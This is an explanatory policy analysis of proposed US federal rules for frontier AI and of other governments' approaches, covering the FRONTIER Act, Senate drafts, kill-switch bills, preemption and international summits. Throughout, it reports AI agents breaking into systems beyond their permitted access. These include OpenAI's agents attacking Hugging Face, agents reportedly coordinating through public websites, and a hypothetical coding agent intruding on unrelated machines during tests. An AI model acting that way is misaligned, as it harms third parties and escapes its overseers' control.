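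In September, Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that they also had a selfish reason to be careful, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. A company that expects to pay for the damage will want to prevent it, and it knows its own models better than any official. A court can then ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable for that particular model, without relying on a checklist written several years earlier.

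This argument depends on strong liability, and the innovation-first side is divided on that. In its Action Plan, the administration called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under the previous president, to make sure they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted the agency to modify or set aside earlier orders that did so. The more developers are shielded from lawsuits and investigations, the weaker the incentive Sacks describes becomes, although the government can drop doubtful legal theories and still hold companies responsible for real damage.

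Supporters of safety-first regulation reply by pointing first to the attack on Hugging Face. Laws against computer intrusion generally punish people who meant to break in, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break in. A civil claim could still succeed, but the victim would face the same difficulties as the hospital in the Heron example and could recover only what the company can pay. Courts also can't deal with incidents that nobody finds out about. Ten House members from both parties wrote to congressional leaders on 15 September that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, MeriTalk reported.

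Existing law may well be enough to deal with a stolen customer database, but it almost certainly isn't enough for a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across every country, because no plausible judgment would fully compensate the victims. People disagree about which of these a legislator should expect, and about whether the threat of bankruptcy deters a company that thinks its rivals will take the same risk anyway.

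### Tests that may turn out to be wrong

A law written in 2023 in response to worries about chatbots might have required developers to test whether a model would answer questions about weapons. A developer could have passed every such test and still released an agent that broke out of its test network. Putting a test in a statute also gives companies a reason to train their models to pass it, whether or not it is still a good measure of safety, and changing the statute takes time.

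Unlike safety-first proposals, the Action Plan would start with agencies building testbeds, publishing guidelines and meeting researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. Regulators would "over time" explore using the results when they apply existing law. The plan also proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies and researchers can try AI tools quickly if they share their data and results openly.

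The economic argument for putting innovation first is sound. Regulators learn about many harms only by watching people use a technology, so a rule that delays use also delays that learning. When mistakes are easy to reverse, society does better to experiment first and regulate afterwards. That conclusion does not hold when a mistake is permanent, and Thierer makes an exception for irreversible harm.

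Colorado offers a limited test of the worry about regulating in haste. In 2024 the state passed a broad AI act, mainly about automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The early law did not last, but Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The change may therefore reflect the strength of the opposition more than any fault in the testing requirements.

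Supporters of safety first answer that a statute can impose a duty to test and let an expert agency update the tests, and that waiting for full understanding could take too long. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October that this year's incidents were "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet", according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Governments can safely learn from failures before they legislate only if those failures stay small for some years, and nobody can currently measure well the risk that the next one will be large.

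### Who can afford to comply

Many costs of regulation are nearly the same for a small company as for a large one. If audits, safety cases and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The start-up may sell itself to the large developer, whose engineers will meanwhile advise the government on the next version of the standard. A law meant to restrain the biggest companies could therefore protect them from competition.

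Developers of open models also object to any law that would require every developer to be able to withdraw its model. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so such a law would in effect ban open release. The Action Plan argues that start-ups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and that academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration would leave the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

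Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave the Security Council an example of their value. He said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Safeguards that stop an attacker can also stop a defender from studying the attack. But developers often build such restrictions into their products without any law requiring it, so the example supports giving trusted defenders better access more clearly than it supports having no safety law.

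Legislators can answer most of the objection about size by exempting smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would not cover a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Such an exemption will keep working only if dangerous abilities remain limited to models above the threshold. If a small company can build a model capable of breaking into banks, exempting that company protects competition but puts the public at risk.

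### The race with China and with attackers

Trump's most frequent argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins". The more careful version is that the leading country will gain a military and economic advantage and shape the systems everyone else uses. On this view, American rules slow only American developers. If China overtakes them, the world will still get frontier AI, but from a government its citizens cannot vote out, and the United States will have lost its influence over how safe that AI is. House Speaker Mike Johnson used a version of this argument against emergency legislation in September, saying that if Congress raced to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Even Amodei's case against a complete pause relies partly on this argument.

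Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Dublin summit that the right people should be able to review models, but that review must not leave companies behind "the folks who are on the malicious side". Attackers do not wait for approval, so defenders whose tools are delayed must face newer attacks with older software. Friar was asking for balance, and OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, so she does not go nearly as far as the administration.

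Altman himself has made the safety-first reply, writing in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." A lead in systems that their own developers cannot control is of doubtful value, and supporters of safety first hope that China, which would face the same danger, might agree to limits. The two sides dispute how far ahead the United States is and what China would do if American developers slowed down. Trump says the country leads "by a lot". If so, it can spend a few more months on testing and stay ahead, and his argument would be stronger if the lead were narrow.

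People who agree that the United States must stay ahead disagree about how. Some would deny China advanced chips, while others would sell American technology widely so that other countries come to depend on it. In February, Kratsios praised Trump for repealing a rule that had restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a "second tier", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In December 2025, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 11 May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

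These approvals are awkward for an administration that says restraint at home would help China, because selling chips to China helps it too. Members of both parties in Congress want to use the annual defence bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the bill. He would limit what American companies may sell to China but leave them largely free to build what they want at home.

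## What national politicians and officials have proposed since the warnings

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Members of both parties were circulating bills and drafts, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final law. Under some proposals, developers would admit outside auditors but decide when to release their models. Others would let the government test or block models, and one would ban a class of systems.

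### The House bill for independent audits

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four other House members. It would have the Commerce Department license outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether the largest developers control catastrophic risks well enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, likes that specialists would do the inspecting and the department would step in only when a catastrophe looked imminent.

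The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model would have to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report by the day of release. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Only a "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed verifier.

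Rep. Obernolte's office presents these tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators. But a developer counts as very large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed verifier, however capable its models were.

### One model's path through the bill

The proposal would apply to Heron, the hypothetical coding agent that broke into unrelated machines in three of 1,000 test jobs, if a very large developer trained it above the threshold. The developer would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before developing, releasing or running a frontier model. It would then have to publish a framework explaining how it looks for dangerous capabilities, protects the model's weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary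 would set minimum requirements for the framework, but the developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

An outside auditor then checks each year whether the developer has followed its framework. A licensed outside verifier, which can see unredacted records and internal systems, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier covers both releases and internal use, and reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer must also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

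The government might still not learn of Heron's three intrusions through the incident rules. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control, a term the bill does not define. Heron's developer could argue that a break-in on a sealed test network doesn't count. That argument would be much weaker if Heron had entered another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

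If the verifier does learn of the intrusions and finds Heron's safeguards inadequate, it recommends repairs, and the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has a week to say whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the government the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

The developer can release Heron at any point in this process. It faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation if it denies the verifier access, misses a deadline or breaks its own framework. But no clause plainly requires it to make the repairs. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules might cover these repairs.

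Only the commerce secretary could stop Heron, and only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A verifier that sees such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order a halt of up to 45 days, during which the courts generally could not review it, and follow it with a renewable 90-day order. The developer could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to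 ten years.

Three intrusions on a test network would almost certainly not justify such an order, so Heron would go on sale. The bill would let outsiders see far more of what frontier developers do than they can now, but it stops short of a safety-first approach because the government would still bear the burden of proof when a model is released.

### What the text leaves open

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no numerical limit and no method for the comparison. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about Heron, and the developer would choose which to hire. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, which gives it a reason to be strict. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless its wilful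 misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

The bill also leaves the meaning of "imminent" unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. A secretary could therefore halt any model that carries such a chance today, though a more cautious one might wait until an attack was close. Under either reading, no other federal official, including the president, could use a different power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

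The computing threshold could also become outdated. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. Congress would therefore have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that fell below it.

The inspections would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the rules took the full 180 days, the requirement to hire one would begin about 18 months after enactment at the earliest.

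LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since begun rewriting it, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. If the July bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

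### Proposals for government testing

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been revising a bill they first introduced in 2023. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, joined the negotiations as chairman of the committee that oversees the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they discussed putting developers under a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products.

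This comes closer to the safety-first approach than the House bill does, because the developer would have to justify itself when asked. Heron's developer, for example, might have to explain why it considered three intrusions in 1,000 jobs acceptable. But the negotiators had not publicly settled what "reasonable" meant. If it meant doing what other laboratories do, developers could comply even if the whole industry were careless. The senators also discussed involving the federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. Reuters got these details from a Senate aide and lobbyists, so they describe a negotiation, not an agreed text.

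On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether anything would appear before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

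An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has firmer terms. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed it in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face daily fines. The bill's weakness, which Kwon and Casper identified, is that the government could not enforce it until a model left the company.

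### Off switches, standards for agents and a ban

Two House bills respond more directly to the summer's break-ins. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend them or shut them down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that this could include cutting off users' access. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, is meant to help people know when such a shutdown is needed. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover AI agents, identify who built them and monitor what they do.

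Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligence. A summary of their bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The definition would be hard to apply because current models already do better than most people at some mental tasks and worse at others. Officials would have to decide in advance which training runs were likely to produce superintelligence, or else wait until a system that the ban was supposed to prevent already existed.

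### Letters and inquiries

On 15 September seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, asking for an urgent response to the break-ins. The members asked for legislation on oversight, security and transparency and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, MeriTalk reported. Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu signed the letter, but it did not single out any of their bills. The House had only that week left before its election break.

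Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September asking for details of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Blumenthal wrote separately to Sam Altman to ask about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate. No law obliges a company to answer a senator's letter, but congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Democrats will control those committees from January and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

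Such inquiries can reveal what happened in a case that legislators already know about, but they are a poor substitute for incident reporting because a senator can't ask about a break-in that no one has disclosed. Investigators also need records of what happened, and Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants developers to preserve the logs of incidents during internal testing. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, objects that the outside review of the Hugging Face attack took place at OpenAI's discretion and on its timetable.

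### Whether federal law should override state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws, and Congress has to decide whether a federal law should replace them. Such preemption has been disputed since at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This year, a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act revived the idea with a three-year freeze. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

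The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as fraud laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind that the clause on "new" obligations is aimed at, so that word does not appear to protect laws already in force.

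On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, the July text would stop a state from requiring reports within 24 hours. The November version would allow that requirement but override a state deadline of 15 days. If a state law had a slower deadline but a broader definition of an incident, someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

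Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that companies need one consistent standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may keep to do it. He also said that differing rules cost small businesses most. These are fair complaints about state technology law, but they only weakly support preemption in the FRONTIER Act, because that bill leaves child safety to the states and few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations.

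Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He said of a three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and the FRONTIER Act covers roughly those risks. Yet his Utah bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and Fiefia plans to bring it back.

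A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would probably give the strictest large state considerable influence over the whole country. Developers train a model once and release much the same version everywhere, so a safety duty in California changes what people in Texas receive. Supporters of preemption can reasonably object that Texans did not elect California's legislature. But a single weak federal rule would leave every state without protection if Congress took years to update it, as its record since 2023 suggests it might.

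### What campaigners and companies ask of Congress

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they ask that "the government, not AI companies" set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also want mandatory, independent evaluation of models before developers use them internally or release them. They say Congress should set a strong minimum and leave states free to go beyond it.

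The July bill meets only part of what the signatories asked for. Its evaluations are independent and cover internal use, but developers choose their own risk thresholds and states could not go further than the bill on the central duties. Trahan's revision would satisfy the signatories on state law. It might also satisfy them on standards, depending on how much detail the Under Secretary could prescribe.

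OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements a week before the letter, citing concern that AI could speed up its own development. The company and the signatories agree that promises are not enough. But a mandatory national requirement can still let each developer write its own standard, as California's SB 53 does, and can also displace stricter state laws. The signatories reject both outcomes, but a general call for national rules does not rule them out. OpenAI doesn't oppose all state rules, since it backed California's law on independent AI auditors around the time the governor's office announced that he had signed it.

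Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or of causing $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Those figures nearly match the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model, while the House bill would let the secretary issue the order and defend it afterwards. Even a few days in court could matter a great deal if agents were already spreading through outside networks.

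### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will take over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Donald Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

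Some Republicans have shown interest. Moran will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI in September. Voters want action as well. An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared mostly about their electricity bills.

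Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. Trump might sign a law on those subjects, but it could leave frontier developers with no new duty to test their models. Democrats have also not agreed on which committees should write an AI bill. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, while some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

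### Britain and Australia

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill. Australia has a parliamentary inquiry and plans for legislation in 2027. Either country could set conditions for selling or using a frontier model within its borders. Australia could, for example, require foreign developers to report any intrusion into Australian systems, such as the one Anthony Albanese described in September, but it would have to enforce that duty against companies whose staff and computers are mostly abroad.

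The table compares the main American proposals for federal oversight of frontier developers.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger developers | Publish safety information, report incidents and, for the biggest developers, hire a licensed verifier | Commerce Department, with federal and participating state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, and prison if wilful | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
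| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Catastrophic risk from AI models; no agreed cut-off | Show reasonable precautions on request and admit government auditors | Commerce secretary, possibly with federal courts | Possible block on release | Talks stalled in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training above 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing before release | Energy Department | Daily fines and no release without compliance | Proposed in 2025; not passed |
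| Anthropic's draft | For a halt, imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Undergo independent evaluation | Commerce Department, through a federal court | Court order blocking the model | Company proposal to Congress |

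## How national policies rank safety and innovation

Almost every government says it wants AI to be both safe and widely used, so it is hard to tell from a policy's slogans what it requires of developers. The table therefore compares policies by which aim comes first in the main official text, what a developer must show before release, who enforces the rules, and what has changed since 2023. It covers seven countries and the EU, whose AI Act applies in all its member states.

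| Government | Aim named first | Needed before a frontier model's release | Enforcer | Main change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Innovation, then security (June 2026 order) | Nothing under federal law; developers may offer early access | No federal AI regulator; states enforce their own laws | Replaced mandatory reporting of test results with voluntary testing |
| EU | The single market and uptake of trustworthy AI, then protection from harm | Risk assessment and documentation, but no approval | European Commission for frontier models; mostly national authorities for uses | Passed the AI Act in 2024; postponed its high-risk duties in 2026 |
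| United Kingdom | Innovation (2023 white paper) | Nothing by law; a state institute tests models by agreement | Existing regulators, none of them for frontier models | Began considering new legal duties in October 2026 |
| China | Development of generative AI, then national security | A security assessment and registration for public services that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Added rules on labelling and on humanlike chatbots |
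| Japan | Research, development and use | Nothing yet | The government, which can investigate and advise but not punish | Passed a promotion law in 2025; drafted penalties in November 2026 |
| South Korea | Development, then trust | Risk assessment for the largest models, but no approval | Ministry of Science and ICT | Brought its AI act into force in January 2026 |
| India | Innovation | Nothing | Existing ministries and regulators | Demanded permission for untested models in 2024, then backed down |
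| Singapore | The public good, largely through adoption | Nothing by law; voluntary testing | Existing regulators | Set up a safety institute in 2024 |

Most of these governments start with promotion, so the first column hardly separates them. Papyshev and Yarime found something similar in *The State's Role in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They read 31 national strategies for what each state planned to do and used software to find recurring topics. Every strategy combined developing AI, controlling it and promoting private business, but in different proportions. East Asian and post-Soviet states wrote most about development, EU members about control, and the United States and Britain about promotion. The study measures how much space each theme takes up, not what companies must do, and most of the laws in the table came later.

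### What the labels hide

The first article of the EU's AI Act begins with the single market and the uptake of AI, despite the EU's reputation for putting safety first. Much of the Act covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

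The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, written for Korean companies that sell in Europe, 이 and 남 (2026) reported that the Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August. So within about a week the EU delayed its rules on hiring software and started enforcing its rules on frontier models. The Omnibus is not evidence of a retreat on frontier safety, because the delay applies to a different part of the Act.

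In August, US officials finished the framework for the voluntary tests in Donald Trump's June order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it, so outsiders could not check what the tests covered or what would count as a bad result. The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September is also voluntary, but the companies have since agreed to deadlines. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

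Britain has an unusually capable AI testing body but no frontier AI law for it to apply. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This reflects the safety-first approach, but he has no statutory power to stop a release on those grounds. The government has promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and is considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

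The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, wants the government to go beyond voluntary cooperation with AI companies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it points out that such cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the state's testers and the company disagree about the model's safety. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the testers, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment.

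Of the governments in the table, only China's makes some developers pass a state check before release, and that check mainly covers a model's output. Under interim measures from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The risks listed in the standard include subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A Chinese version of Heron, the hypothetical coding agent that broke into other machines, could easily pass such a test, and might not have to take it if only businesses used the agent. Official guidance from 2025 discusses loss of control, but developers have no legal duty to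 follow it.

China is also pushing AI into use quickly. Its government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which the Commons committee expects to speed adoption worldwide. But the government will give up a popular product when it dislikes the social effects. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable their humanlike custom agents before rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. China controls speech tightly but leaves developers fairly free on the dangers that worry Western safety researchers.

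### Two promotion laws with different duties

Japan and South Korea both passed AI acts with "development" in the title, and commentators often group them together as friendly to innovation. Japan's 2025 act imposes no penalties. The government can investigate and advise, but some companies declined to cooperate with its inquiries. On 18 November 2026, an official working group proposed adding enforceable duties. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, with penalties only for failing to comply with reporting requirements or orders. Foreign companies with enough users in Japan would have the same duties. The group still considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development itself and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting it.

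If Heron lacked proper safeguards, the Japanese government would first recommend a correction, then order one if the developer ignored the recommendation without good reason. Only a company that defied the order or refused to supply information could face a fine. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that fines might reach 100 million yen (about $627,000), though the official draft of 27 November gives no figure. A bill is expected in parliament in 2027. Google asked the working group not to impose any duties before release, while Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient.

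South Korea's act already requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and requires companies to tell users when content comes from generative AI. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government is spending the first year on guidance instead of punishment. In 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, Amazon Web Services executive Frederico Costa praised the decision to put guidance first, saying that companies can comply properly only once standards and guidance exist. Korea therefore imposes more duties than Japan, though Japan may soon have larger fines. Either country's fine would be negligible to a developer with billions in revenue, but the developer might well care about being seen to defy a government.

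South Korea's spending shows its priorities more clearly than its statute does. Only two of the government's 533 AI projects for 2026 directly address harms, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe*. Together they receive about 1.4 billion won of a 9.9 trillion won AI budget, or roughly one won in every 7,000. These figures probably understate the government's work on safety, since a project to make AI more reliable might not mention harm. The ethics principles that the government announced in August do little to correct the imbalance, since they are a declaration of values with no legal force, according to experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026).

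### India's reversal and Singapore's tests

In March 2024 India briefly tried something close to licensing, when its technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the demand within about two weeks. The episode shows how quickly a government can back down when its own start-ups object, but it is weak evidence about whether prior approval works, because there was no time to apply it. Government guidelines from November 2025 list "Innovation over Restraint" among their principles and rely mainly on existing law.

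Singapore also lacks a frontier safety law and promotes adoption, but it funds work on whether AI is safe. It agreed in 2023 to build evaluation tools with Britain, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, and is preparing a second edition of an international list of safety research priorities. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that small states cannot dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere. She saw testing and common standards as the ways they can still contribute, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Singapore's tests could help a larger country enforce a law, though Singapore does not require developers to pass them.

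### The summits, from safety to impact

Each international AI summit has had a different name. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

At Bletchley, 28 governments and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China or India, then agreed with leading developers on a statement about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their view that new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Governments accepted a role in ensuring that outsiders ran some of the tests. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said companies should not "mark their own homework". But the statement left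 each country to act under its own laws, and no government promised to block a model that failed.

Ministers in Seoul included innovation in the title of their statement, "advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", but their commitments on danger became more specific. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 governments and the EU promised to agree on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They named models that could evade human oversight or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. India signed the ministerial statement, but China did not.

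The emphasis changed at the Paris summit of 2025, which ended with investment pledges of more than $100 billion. The United States and Britain declined to sign its final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The United States thought the summit too cautious, and Vice-President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety". Britain objected partly that the text said too little about national security, so its refusal should not be counted as a vote for innovation.

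More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. It contained only voluntary initiatives, which made it easier to sign. Some of the sharpest discussion of safety took place at side events. At the meeting where Teo spoke, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them.

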